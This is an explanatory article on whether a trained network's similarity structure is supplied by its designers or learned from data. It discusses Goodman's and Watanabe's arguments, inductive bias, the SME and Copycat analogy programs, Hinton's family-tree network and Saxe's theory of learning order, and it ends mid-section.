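# Whether a Trained Network's Similarity Structure Is Supplied by Designers or Learned

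## What similarity structure is and why generalisation needs one

A system's similarity structure is the pattern of which inputs or concepts it treats as close together, far apart, or related in the same way. Any system that applies past experience to new cases needs one, because a new case almost never repeats an old one exactly. A spam filter, for example, has to group a new email with some earlier emails and not others, and a doctor reading a scan does much the same with earlier patients' scans.

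AI systems have obtained this structure in two ways. The builders of early analogy programs wrote the likenesses in by hand, as symbols and links between symbols. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and likenesses then show up as distances between the network's internal states, without anyone writing them in. The designers still choose a great deal, including the network's layout and training goal. To make a network generalise differently, it helps to know how much of its similarity structure comes from those choices and how much from the examples, because that determines whether to change the design or the examples.

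### Representations and the similarity matrix

An input to a network, such as a word or a photograph, passes through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. That list is the input's representation at that layer. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, so any two inputs have a distance and an angle between them at each layer.

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two representations with the inner product or the cosine. The inner product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Scoring every pair in a set of n items gives an n × n table called the similarity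 matrix, or Gram matrix. The matrix records the relations between items without their coordinates. Rotating all the vectors together changes the activations but not the matrix.

The choice of score can change which vectors count as most similar. The vector (1, 0) is more similar to (2, 2) than to (1, 0.2) by inner product (2 against 1), but more similar to (1, 0.2) by cosine (0.98 against 0.71). Whoever analyses the network chooses the score, including scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compare two whole matrices.

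### Surface and relational similarity

A single similarity score per pair does not show whether two things share attributes or relations, a distinction that matters for analogy. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) defines attributes as predicates with one argument (X is red, X is large) and relations as predicates with two or more (X is larger than Y, X collides with Y). Two things have surface similarity when they share attributes. They have relational similarity when their parts stand in the same relations, whatever the parts look like. Comparing an atom to the solar system relies on relations such as "revolves around" and "more massive than", not on the sun's heat or colour. The paper also reports that when asked how a cloud is like a sponge, a typical five-year-old answers that both are round and fluffy, while a typical adult answers that both hold water and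 give it back later.

Analogy requires more than ordinary generalisation, which requires only that a system can find which known items lie near a new one. Finlayson and Winston (2006), in *The Goldilocks Hypothesis*, describe the usual stages of analogical reasoning, in which a person retrieves an earlier case from memory, maps its parts onto the parts of the new case, and transfers conclusions across. Their account of mapping comes from Gentner's structure-mapping theory, under which two descriptions must share structure to be analogous. In the analogy between an atom and the solar system, for example, the electron has to correspond to a planet even though the two share almost no attributes.

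Vectors can represent a simple form of relational similarity. For example, if four items are at a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0), c = (0, 5) and d = (1, 5), then a and c are far apart, but the step from a to b is identical to the step from c to d. The inner product (b − a)·(d − c) measures the similarity of the two steps. It expands to b·d − b·c − a·d + a·c, which combines four entries in the similarity matrix. The matrix can therefore contain relational similarity that no single entry shows. This example matches only one relation, whereas people, according to Medin and colleagues, prefer analogies based on connected systems of relations to analogies based on isolated ones.

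### How similarity decides a prediction

Hahn and Chater observe that many psychological theories explain cognition as generalisation from a large store of remembered instances, and all such theories depend on the similarity between new instances and old ones.

Suppose a forager knows that a small red item is edible and a large green one is inedible, and then finds a small green one. It matches the edible item in size and the inedible item in colour, so the forager can't infer whether it is edible without some weighting of the two features. Let the distance between two items be 2 if their sizes differ, plus 0.5 if their colours differ, and let their similarity be exp(−distance), which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The new item differs from the edible one only in colour, so their similarity is exp(−0.5) = 0.61. It differs from the inedible one only in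 size, so their similarity is exp(−2) = 0.14. The forager therefore classifies the new item as edible, because it is more similar to the edible one.

| | Small red (edible) | Large green (inedible) | Small green (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small red (edible) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Large green (inedible) | 0.08 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Small green (new) | 0.61 | 0.14 | 1 |

If the weights are swapped, to 0.5 for size and 2 for colour, the scores of 0.61 and 0.14 also swap, and the forager classifies the new item as inedible from the same two labelled examples. With equal weights, the scores tie and the forager cannot classify the item.

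A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of any two inputs and can be used to compute predictions. The simplest method labels each known item +1 for edible or −1 for inedible, multiplies each label by that item's similarity to the new one, and adds up the products. The original weights give 0.61 − 0.14 = +0.47 and the swapped weights give −0.47. This kind of learner can make all its predictions from the labels and the similarity matrix, without looking at the items themselves. The exponential form has a history in psychology, where Roger Shepard proposed in 1987, as a universal law, that generalisation falls off roughly exponentially with distance in a psychological space.

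### Why data alone cannot fix similarity

One might hope that enough data would settle the weights. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several arguments that data cannot do this unaided.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argues in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020) that similarity alone cannot tell us what to predict. If several measurements of a material's pressure and volume fall on a straight line, a new measurement on that line will resemble them in that respect. But any other value would resemble them too, because some curve passes through all the old points and the new one. Goodman can therefore say that the future will be like the past, but not in what way. He suggests that our inductive practice may instead determine some of our standards of similarity.

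Goodman's better-known puzzle concerns vocabulary. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that learning by induction requires distinguishing predicates that a learner may project onto new cases from those that it may not.

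Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, traced that distinction to an innate flair for natural kinds. Green emeralds resemble one another more than grue ones do, by a standard that people already have. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his argument that this standard is innate. A learner rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine argued that without some prior spacing of qualities, nobody could acquire a habit, because every stimulus would be equally similar to the rewarded one.

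The physicist Satosi Watanabe turned this last thought into a theorem, which he named after Andersen's ugly duckling. Suppose similarity means the number of predicates that two things share, and suppose every possible predicate counts. A predicate over a finite set of objects amounts to a subset, namely the objects it is true of. The three items in the foraging example have 2³ = 8 subsets:

- the subset with all three items, and the empty one;
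- three subsets with a single item each;
- small red and small green, which is the predicate "small";
- large green and small green, which is the predicate "green";
- small red and large green, which is the predicate "red exactly when small".

Every pair shares exactly 2 of the 8 predicates, one of which is the predicate true of everything. The other is "small" for the two small items, "green" for the two green items, and "red exactly when small" for the small red item and the large green one, which differ in both features. In general, a subset that contains both x and y may include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such subsets for any x and y. Goodman reaches the same count in his seventh stricture, though he leaves out the empty subset and so has 7 predicates for three objects.

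Which predicates count as simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Most readers will find "red exactly when small" contrived because it is built from simpler predicates. But someone who grew up with "green" and "red exactly when small" as basic words would have to define "small" as a compound. They would say that a thing is small when exactly one of those two words applies to it. Grue relies on the same change of basic vocabulary, and Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both cases.

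The ugly duckling theorem assumes that every subset counts as a predicate and that all predicates count equally. Dropping either assumption allows some pairs of objects to be more similar than others. Imafuku (2025) drops the second in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* by treating each predicate as the output of a computer program p and giving the program a weight of e^(−β|p|), where |p| is its length and β sets how strongly length matters. Two objects are then more similar when programs whose sets contain both account for more of the total weight of programs whose sets contain one. At β = 0, length doesn't matter and all pairs are equally similar again, as in Watanabe's theorem. As β grows, the shortest programs dominate, and y resembles x when a short program can produce y from x. This works, but the preference for short programs doesn't come from observing x and y, and a program's length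 depends partly on the programming language.

Goodman also considered weights, but distrusted them because the importance of a property changes with the occasion. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander notices the shape and colour of the luggage, the pilot cares about its weight, and the passengers care about its destination and ownership. Which bags are most alike depends on who compares them and when. *Trouble with overall similarity* argues further that a useful overall similarity requires more likeness in one respect to make up for less in another, and that no such balance exists, so a formula like the forager's simply imposes one.

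Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, brought the problem into machine learning in 1980. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, beyond strict consistency with the training examples. The foraging world has four kinds of item (small or large, red or green), so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways of labelling them edible or inedible. The two known labels rule out all but 4 of these. Two of those 4 make the small green item edible and two make it inedible, so a learner with no preference among them cannot predict which it is. Further examples do not help, because the remaining labellings always split evenly over any item outside the training set. A preference that breaks the tie is called an inductive bias. Such a bias can also do harm, because a learner with a fixed language for describing concepts can never learn a concept that the language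 cannot express. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) point this out in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* and suggest a framework for extending the language automatically.

These arguments prove that something besides the training data must rank some generalisations above others, but not that a person must write the ranking down. Quine thought the ranking came from natural selection. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls the sense of similarity an animal endowment, presumably a product of evolution, and adds that it changes as a person matures and as scientific theory sets new standards. The arguments also do not establish how detailed the ranking must be, since a mild preference for smooth curves and a complete hand-written table of similarities are both biases in Mitchell's sense. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence,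 sorted philosophical problems into those the field had to solve and those it had to evade, and in his *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) he placed Quine's problem in the second group.

Research on people supports the view that similarity can start from a bias and still change with experience. Medin and colleagues accept Goodman's point that the explanation comes from the constraints on predicates, but they argue that these constraints are systematic enough to study. People agree fairly well when they rate similarity, and the basis of their ratings shifts with knowledge in regular ways. For example, beginners in physics group problems by surface features, while experts group them by underlying principle.

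### What "supplied" and "learned" mean

Every learning system has some bias before training, and the data always have some effect on it, so "supplied" and "learned" need to be defined by a test. A feature of a similarity structure is supplied if changing a person's design choice, with the data held fixed, changes the feature. It is learned if changing the training data, with the design held fixed, changes the feature. By these definitions, a feature can be both supplied and learned.

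So far, somebody has set the forager's weights for size and colour, but suppose the forager instead fits them to experience. The fitting rule is that each known item must be closer to another item of its own class, if there is one, than to any item of the other class. The forager then finds that a third item, large and red, is inedible. This item must be closer to the large green item, which differs from it in colour, than to the small red one, which differs in size. Size must therefore weigh more than colour, so the forager classes the small green item as edible. If the large red item had been edible, the same rule would have made colour weigh more and the small green item would have been classed as inedible. The weights are learned because they depend on the third item's label. Yet the forager could use that label only because somebody had already chosen the two features, the distance formula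 and the fitting rule. The labels in the first case also fit the hypothesis that only items both small and red are edible, which would make the small green item inedible.

| Source of similarity | In the foraging example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written entries (supplied) | Weights of 2 and 0.5 | Change an entry |
| Inductive bias of the design (supplied) | The features, the distance formula, the fitting rule | Change the design and keep the data |
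| Data (learned) | The label on the large red item | Change the data and keep the design |

Hand-written entries are, strictly speaking, an extreme kind of bias, but they belong in a separate row because the person who writes them knows in advance which similarities the system will have, whereas someone who picks a network design usually does not.

*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports a similar test on real networks, in which the experimenters changed the data. The networks learned to classify images by shape, and the experimenters varied how reliably the shape's position predicted the answer. For each network, they computed the cosine similarity between the representations of every pair of 1,000 test images. When position carried no information, images of the same shape had similar representations, and the similarities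 showed no pattern by position. At a level of 0.9, where position nearly always predicted the answer, the pattern by shape had faded and a clear pattern by horizontal position had replaced it. Accuracy on the test images had also fallen almost to chance, as in the forager's reversal but on a larger scale.

*Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity* (2024) describes further training of one image network, CorNet, on quadrilaterals with different objectives. One objective moved shapes with similar geometric features closer together and the others further apart. Another trained the network to name which of 11 categories a quadrilateral belonged to. The resulting models showed a double dissociation, with one model's error rates more like those of people and another's more like those of monkeys. Category labels are themselves a kind of data, so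 the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the objective, but the designers did choose the different objectives.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave networks a problem close to the forager's original dilemma. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on pictures in which two features, such as colour and shape, predicted the label equally well. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could read each feature from the activations. The classifier read colour more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture. The less readable feature was sometimes harder to read than it had been before training. The untrained networks, whose weights were random, already showed the same order of colour, shape and texture. When Hermann and Lampinen made only one feature relevant to the label, training strengthened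 that feature and partly suppressed the rest, so the labels also had an effect. Nobody had programmed in the preference for colour, which probably came from the networks' design. The experiment cannot confirm this by the test above, because both networks showed the same order and both are convolutional, meaning that they scan an image with small filters.

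## Similarity written by hand: SME, Copycat and the dispute over them

The source of a likeness is easier to trace in the analogy programs of the 1980s and 1990s than in a trained network, because people wrote the programs' symbols and rules by hand. One of these programs, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), compares descriptions of any subject, while another, Copycat, solves puzzles about strings of letters. In a dispute over the two programs, researchers on each side accused the other of building the answers into its program.

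### How SME matches water flow to heat flow

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) presents SME as a working version of the mapping stage in Gentner's structure-mapping theory. SME leaves retrieval and the checking of conclusions to other programs. The paper's main example compares water flowing through a pipe from a beaker to a vial with heat flowing along a bar from a cup of coffee to an ice cube.

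SME receives each situation as a list of propositions. The familiar situation is the base and the new one is the target.

| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)) | GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)) |
| GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)) | – |
| CAUSE(the pressure difference, the flow) | – |
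| LIQUID(water), FLAT-TOP(water) | LIQUID(coffee), FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

FLOW, GREATER and CAUSE are relations, and LIQUID and FLAT-TOP are attributes. PRESSURE, TEMPERATURE and DIAMETER are functions, which map an object to a quantity.

SME begins by listing pairs of items that might correspond, called match hypotheses. Relations and attributes can match only if their names are identical. Functions with different names can match, and so can objects, but only when they fill the same position in two statements that already match. For example, GREATER matches GREATER, which allows the beaker's pressure to match the coffee's temperature, which in turn allows the beaker to match the coffee. This procedure gives 14 match hypotheses, some of them misleading. Diameter can match temperature just as pressure can, and water can match coffee because both are liquids with flat tops. (Falkenhainer and colleagues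 used their rules for literal similarity here, which count attributes. Their rules for analogy ignore an attribute unless it belongs to some larger structure.)

The program then combines the match hypotheses into the largest sets that satisfy two constraints. Under the one-to-one constraint, each item corresponds to at most one item on the other side. Under parallel connectivity, if two statements correspond, their arguments must correspond too, in the same order. Matching the two FLOW statements therefore commits SME to matching the beaker with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, the water with the heat and the pipe with the bar. Water can't then match coffee as well. Three mappings survive:

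- pressure matches temperature, and the two flows match;
- diameter matches temperature;
- water matches coffee.

SME groups the flow match with the pressure match, not the diameter match, because the CAUSE statement in the base connects the flow to the pressure difference. The target has no matching statement, so SME copies this one over and replaces each water-flow item with its heat-flow counterpart. This produces the candidate inference that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. Neither of the other mappings produces an inference. SME cannot check whether the inference is true, because its only information about heat and water is in the two lists.

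To rank the mappings, SME gives each match hypothesis a score between 0 and 1. A match passes 80% of its score down to the matches between its arguments, and when a match receives two scores, a and b, they combine as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The FLOW match has a score of 0.79, so the match between pipe and bar receives 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.63. The match between beaker and coffee receives 0.63 from the FLOW match, 0.57 from the pressure match and 0.57 from the diameter match, which combine to 1 − 0.37 × 0.43 × 0.43 = 0.93. A mapping's score is the sum of its matches' scores. The three mappings score 5.99, 3.94 and 2.44, in the order listed above. SME implements systematicity, the preference for connected systems of relations over isolated facts, by passing scores down in this way.

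### What people supplied to SME

SME matched pressure with temperature using the positions of the two words in the lists, without anyone supplying the match. It could do so only because somebody had described both situations with the same words, GREATER and FLOW.

Falkenhainer and colleagues tested how much these shared names matter by letting any predicate match any other. SME then produced 74 match hypotheses instead of 14 and 26 mappings instead of three. Four mappings tied for the highest score. Two matched pressure with temperature and two matched diameter with temperature, so the scores no longer distinguished the useful analogy from the useless one.

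The wording matters for the same reason. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, point out that SME can't match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee" if the descriptions use the relations LOUDER and BIGGER. It can match them if somebody rewrites the same facts to say that Fred's loudness is GREATER than Gina's and Bruno's size is GREATER than Peewee's.

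People also chose the match rules, and an experiment with short stories shows their effect. In the original story, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses. She offers him feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Falkenhainer and colleagues compared this with two other stories. In one, a country offers to sell computers to a neighbour that has attacked it, and the neighbour promises to leave it alone. In the other, an eagle gives tail feathers to a sportsman, who later uses them on the bolt that kills her. The rules for analogy scored the country story's match with the original at 22.4 and the eagle story's at 16.8. The rules for "mere appearance", which match only attributes and simple relations, reversed the order, with 7.7 for the eagle story and 6.4 for the country story. The descriptions stayed the same throughout, so by the test in the previous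 section, whoever chose the rules supplied the ranking.

Both rankings fit human behaviour across all five sets of stories in the study. People judged the analogous stories to be sounder matches, but the superficially similar ones reminded them of the original more often. The rules therefore reflect part of how people compare stories, even though SME did not learn them from people's judgements.

### PHINEAS, which learned a theory by analogy

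Falkenhainer also built a larger program, PHINEAS, which used SME to learn about physics. In one example, its input described a hot horseshoe cooling in water while the water warmed, until the two temperatures were equal. PHINEAS had a theory of liquid flow but none of heat flow, so it could not explain the change.

PHINEAS therefore retrieved an earlier observation with a similar pattern, in which water ran from a beaker to a vial until the pressures were equal. SME compared the two records and matched pressure with temperature, the amount of liquid with heat, the beaker with the horseshoe, and the vial with the water. PHINEAS then ran SME again, with these matches held fixed, to compare its theory of liquid flow with the horseshoe situation. Very little in the horseshoe situation matched the theory, so SME carried most of the theory over as candidate inferences. According to these inferences,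 heat flows between the two objects if a path connects them, at a rate that depends on the temperature difference.

Nothing in the horseshoe situation corresponded to the pipe, so SME inserted a placeholder for it. PHINEAS then searched its background knowledge about paths and found that immersion or physical contact might serve as one. In the full design, PHINEAS also simulates the new theory to check whether it reproduces the original observation.

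PHINEAS learned something from an observation, because it added to its store a theory that nobody had written. But its input already described temperature as a function of heat, so it did not have to invent the idea of heat as a quantity. It also found the water example through an index of behaviour types made for physics, such as two quantities approaching each other. Forbus and colleagues call this retrieval method the least psychologically plausible part of the program.

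### How Copycat lets concepts slip

*Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001) describes Copycat, a program Mitchell developed with Douglas Hofstadter. Its puzzles have the form "if abc changes to abd, what does kji change to?" The program has the order of the alphabet in both directions but no information about what the letters look or sound like. The alphabet does not wrap around, so z has no successor.

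SME matches two relations only if they have the same name, but Copycat allows one concept to take the place of another, which Mitchell calls slippage. The Slipnet, a network of concepts such as "rightmost", "successor", "group" and "opposite", determines which slippages are possible by linking concepts that can slip into each other. Each link has a numerical weight that affects how easily the slippage happens. Each concept also has a number called its conceptual depth, and deeper concepts are less likely to slip. Concepts become more or less active as the program runs. When "opposite" is active, slippages between opposites, such as "successor" and "predecessor", become easier.

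Copycat builds its structures using small pieces of code called codelets. A codelet might propose that b is the successor of a, that two neighbouring letters form a group, or that a letter in one string corresponds to a letter in the other. Other codelets test the proposal and may build the structure or replace it with a rival. Codelets choose partly at random, and a number called the temperature controls how random the choices are. The temperature starts at 100 and falls as the codelets build a more coherent set of structures, which makes later choices less random. It can rise again if structures break.

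If Copycat describes the change from abc to abd as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", it can adapt this rule to kji in several ways.

| Answer | Slippage | Adapted rule |
|---|---|---|
| kjj | None | Replace the rightmost letter by its successor |
| lji | "Rightmost" becomes "leftmost" | Replace the leftmost letter by its successor |
| kjh | "Successor" becomes "predecessor" | Replace the rightmost letter by its predecessor |

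One gets the literal answer, kjj, by ignoring that kji runs backwards through the alphabet. Reading the string from right to left, as i, j, k, gives lji, because the sequence then rises like abc and k corresponds to c. Reading it from left to right as a falling sequence gives kjh, because i then corresponds to c and the change goes down the alphabet instead of up. Mitchell reports that most people answer lji and some prefer kjh.

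When the string to change is xyz instead of kji, Copycat may need both slippages at once. It can't replace z with its successor, because z has none. But abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet and xyz stops at the end, so "first" can slip to "last", "rightmost" to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor". The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which gives wyz.

Mitchell also traces one run on the string mrrjjj, whose letters form no alphabetical sequence. After 96 codelets, the program had linked a, b and c as successors, and the temperature was 76. Later the codelets grouped the two r's and the three j's, and eventually treated the single m as a group too, which is normally very unlikely. The group lengths 1, 2 and 3 now formed a rising sequence like abc. "Letter" slipped to "group" and "letter category" to "length", so the program added a fourth j and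 answered mrrjjjj, with the temperature at 11.

Other runs ended differently because Copycat makes some choices at random. In 1,000 runs, it answered mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj only 42 times. The average final temperature was 43 for mrrkkk and 21 for mrrjjjj. Mitchell takes the lower temperature to mean that mrrjjjj is the better answer by the program's standards, though it is harder to find.

### The dispute over hand-coded input

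In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected that SME leaves out the most important part of analogy, high-level perception. By this they mean making sense of complex data at a conceptual level, which includes deciding what in a situation is worth representing. SME starts after somebody has made that decision. They also argued that perception can't be separated from the rest of cognition even in principle, so SME's defenders could not assume that another module would supply the representations. Their own model builds representations and maps them in the same process.

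Morrison and Dietrich (1995), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, divide the criticism into three parts. Hand-coding becomes a fallacy when the programmer encodes everything needed to complete the task. Rigidity means the program can't revise its representations along the way. "20-20 hindsight" means the programmer can select the right facts only by knowing, at least roughly, which analogy the program should find. The water example supports the last criticism, because whoever wrote the description of water flow already knew that pressure causes the flow and that the comparison would be with temperature.

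Forbus and colleagues replied that SME's input usually also contains irrelevant facts and misleading matches. The diameters and flat tops in the water example are misleading, but they are a weak test because the people who included them already knew the answer.

Their better reply is that SME had also run on descriptions generated by other programs. The 1989 paper had already reported that SME produced fewer spurious interpretations of the water and heat example when it used descriptions from a physics program called GIZMO than when it used many of the hand-written ones. PHINEAS, which appeared in the same paper, computed many of its own representations. A later program, MARS, used SME and worked examples generated by teaching software to solve thermodynamics problems. The accusation that SME works only when somebody tailors the input to the analogy is therefore wrong.

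But people had written those programs too. PHINEAS, for example, relied on Forbus's general system for reasoning about physical processes and on physical theories written in that system's vocabulary. Two descriptions from such a program share a predicate because its programmers chose to use the same predicate for both. The reply shows that nobody needs to prepare the input for each new analogy, but not that the similarity comes from anywhere other than human design.

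Forbus and colleagues made the same complaint about Copycat. They said its designers had selected every possible slippage in advance, along with the link weights and conceptual depths, and that the only constraint on those numbers was that Copycat should behave in an appealing way. They asked whether, if "abc" becomes "abd", "Mercury, Venus, Earth" should become "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter". Copycat could choose Mars only if somebody had already added a link between "preceding in the alphabet" and "closer to the sun". Burns (1995), reviewing Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, had raised a similar worry about the codelets, which the designer also writes in advance.

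This objection to Copycat stands, because Mitchell's own description confirms that the program starts every problem with the same concepts in the same state. Context influences which slippages happen within a run, so nobody wrote down the answer mrrjjjj, but context can only select from likenesses already in the Slipnet. SME has an advantage here because it can pair two functions that nobody has linked before. But it would solve the planet puzzle only if somebody had described both the alphabet and the solar system with a common relation such as GREATER. Forbus and colleagues accept that SME needs some shared elements and argue that people do too.

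They also counted the contents of the two systems to answer the charge that SME works only with tiny representations. PHINEAS had 174 relational predicates to Copycat's 26, and one of its examples used 88 relations, while a typical Copycat puzzle used 15. These counts rebut the charge about size, but a larger vocabulary written by people also means more human choices about what resembles what, which is a point against PHINEAS on the question of where similarity comes from.

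The claim that perception and mapping are inseparable has the least support. Mitchell herself, in a 1993 analysis that Forbus and colleagues cite, separated the parts of Copycat that build representations from the parts that compare them. PHINEAS also alternates between building and comparing. When a mapping leaves open what corresponds to the pipe, for example, it uses background knowledge to fill in the representation. Two processes can depend heavily on each other and still be distinct, as Forbus and colleagues say of breathing and blood circulation.

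Morrison and Dietrich thought the dispute rested on a mistake. In their terms, structure-mapping researchers take a "horizontal" view of analogy, studying what all analogies have in common once the representations exist, while Hofstadter's group takes a "vertical" view, studying how the representations arise. For Morrison and Dietrich, SME models how a person understands an analogy offered by someone else, so hand-coded input may be legitimate. They add that Gentner's papers had left it unclear whether her theory also covered the creation of new analogies.

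This distinction fairly explains why the two groups talked past each other. But the origin of similarity is a vertical question, so the distinction justifies leaving it out of SME but doesn't answer it. Copycat does address the question, though only within an alphabet whose similarities its designers had already listed. SME's developers later came closer to their critics on this point when Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) named hand-coded representations as one of three limitations of most work on modelling analogy, including some of their own.

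### Explicit mapping over learned representations

The 1998 reply also suggests where a shared vocabulary might come from. It cites an experiment by Kotovsky and Gentner in which four-year-olds had to decide whether black-grey-black goes with big-little-big or with big-big-little. At first they chose at random. They could see the match after intensive practice with a single dimension, or after learning words for patterns such as symmetry. Forbus and colleagues speculate that young children describe each kind of experience in its own terms and gradually learn to use shared ones. If so, the identical predicates that SME needs could be learned.

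*A Model for Learning Structured Representations of Similarity and Relative Magnitude from Experience* (Doumas and Martin, 2021) proposes a way for a network to learn such predicates. The model starts with codes for absolute magnitudes, such as the sizes of individual objects. Comparing two codes produces a signal for "more", "less" or "same" that does not depend on the particular sizes. The model learns to treat these signals as roles that objects can fill, and combines the roles into relations such as "larger than". The model therefore learns the relation, but its designers supply the magnitude codes, the comparison process and the method of binding a role to an object.

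In *Two Computational Approaches to Visual Analogy*, Ichien and colleagues (2023) gave people and models analogy problems made from images of cars and car parts. Two neural networks had been trained on these problems. A third model used learned representations of cars and their parts, but compared them with a general mapping procedure that required no training on analogies. Only this third model resembled people in the main features of its performance. It had learned what car parts look like, but its designers chose to represent a car by its parts and wrote the rule for comparing them. The study tested only two networks trained on analogies, so it leaves open whether a different network could learn the comparison rule too.

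## How training turns examples into categories

SME and Copycat compare things using a vocabulary that people wrote in advance. By contrast, the network in Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) began with no information about which of its items were alike. The items were the members of two families, and the network learned which members were alike from a list of facts about who was related to whom.

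### Hinton's family trees

One family was English and the other Italian. Each had 12 members, and the two trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart in the same position. Colin's counterpart was Alfonso. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, gave 104 facts of the form "Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer". The network received a person and a relationship and had to produce the right person or people.

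Each of the 24 people had one input unit. To ask about Colin, Hinton set Colin's unit to 1 and the others to 0. He chose these codes because any two have an inner product of 0, so they contain no information about who resembles whom. The person units fed into a hidden layer of only six units, too few for each person to have one. The relationship units fed into another six, and two more layers combined the results before the output.

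Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error in the output and then changes all the weights slightly to reduce that error. After 1,500 passes through the facts, the network answered all 100 correctly. It also got all four held-out facts right, and three of the four when Hinton repeated the training from different random weights. Eight answers are a small sample, but a method that only recorded which people went together would have picked the wrong person, because the two people in a held-out fact had never appeared together as question and answer during training.

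The weights into the six person units showed which features the network had learned. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these features appears in the training facts. No unit encoded sex, although most people would think it an obvious way to group relatives. Hinton's explanation is that each relationship word already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so knowing the sex of the first person adds little. He expected that including a word like "spouse" would have made the network more likely to encode sex.

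Most of the units ignored nationality, so Colin and Alfonso had similar representations. A weight change that helped with a fact about one therefore tended to help with the matching fact about the other. In every test case, the network also slightly activated the answer's counterpart in the other family. Colin and Alfonso share no relatives, only the same position in a tree, so their similarity is relational. The network had no separate mapping procedure like SME's, but it did have shared predicates, because Hinton used the same input unit for "aunt" in both families, much as SME needs the same word in both descriptions.

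### Why strong patterns come first

Hinton wrote that he knew of no general theory of how a set of examples should determine generalisations, so he could only show that the results were sensible in particular cases. David Rumelhart, who had developed backpropagation with him, later built a similar network for facts about plants and animals. Given an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", it produced a set of properties, such as "fly". When researchers simulated networks of this type, the hidden representations separated in a regular order, first animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items from one another.

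*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains this order by solving a simpler network exactly. The network multiplies an input x by one weight matrix to get the hidden representation, h = W¹x, then multiplies h by a second matrix to get the predicted properties, W²h. It applies no other operations, so it is called a deep linear network. A single matrix could compute the same function, but it would learn differently.

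The training data enter the theory through the input-output correlation matrix, which has a row for each property and a column for each item, and records how strongly each property goes with each item. Singular value decomposition rewrites this matrix as a sum of modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, v is a pattern over the items, u is a pattern over the properties, and the singular value s measures how strongly the two patterns are associated. For example, in one mode v might contrast animals with plants, while u contrasts moving with having roots.

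Saxe and colleagues assume small random initial weights, small training steps and uncorrelated inputs. Each mode then grows independently of the others. If a is the mode's current strength in the network, it grows at a rate of 2a(s − a)/τ, where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Starting from a₀, its strength at time t is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

The growth rate includes the mode's current strength, a, as a factor because the mode passes through both layers, and the weights in each layer grow in proportion to those in the other. A mode therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it approaches its final strength, s. A larger s shortens the slow phase, so the time needed to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s. In a network with a single layer of weights, every mode approaches its final strength at the same proportional rate,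 so the network learns all the distinctions together.

### A worked example with four items

The following property table is adapted from an example by Saxe and colleagues. Each item has its own input unit, as in Hinton's network.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
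| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the network sees each item equally often, this table is the correlation matrix, apart from a constant factor that only changes the time scale. Every item has three properties. It shares two of them with the other member of its kingdom and one with each member of the other kingdom. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of this 4 × 4 table of counts:

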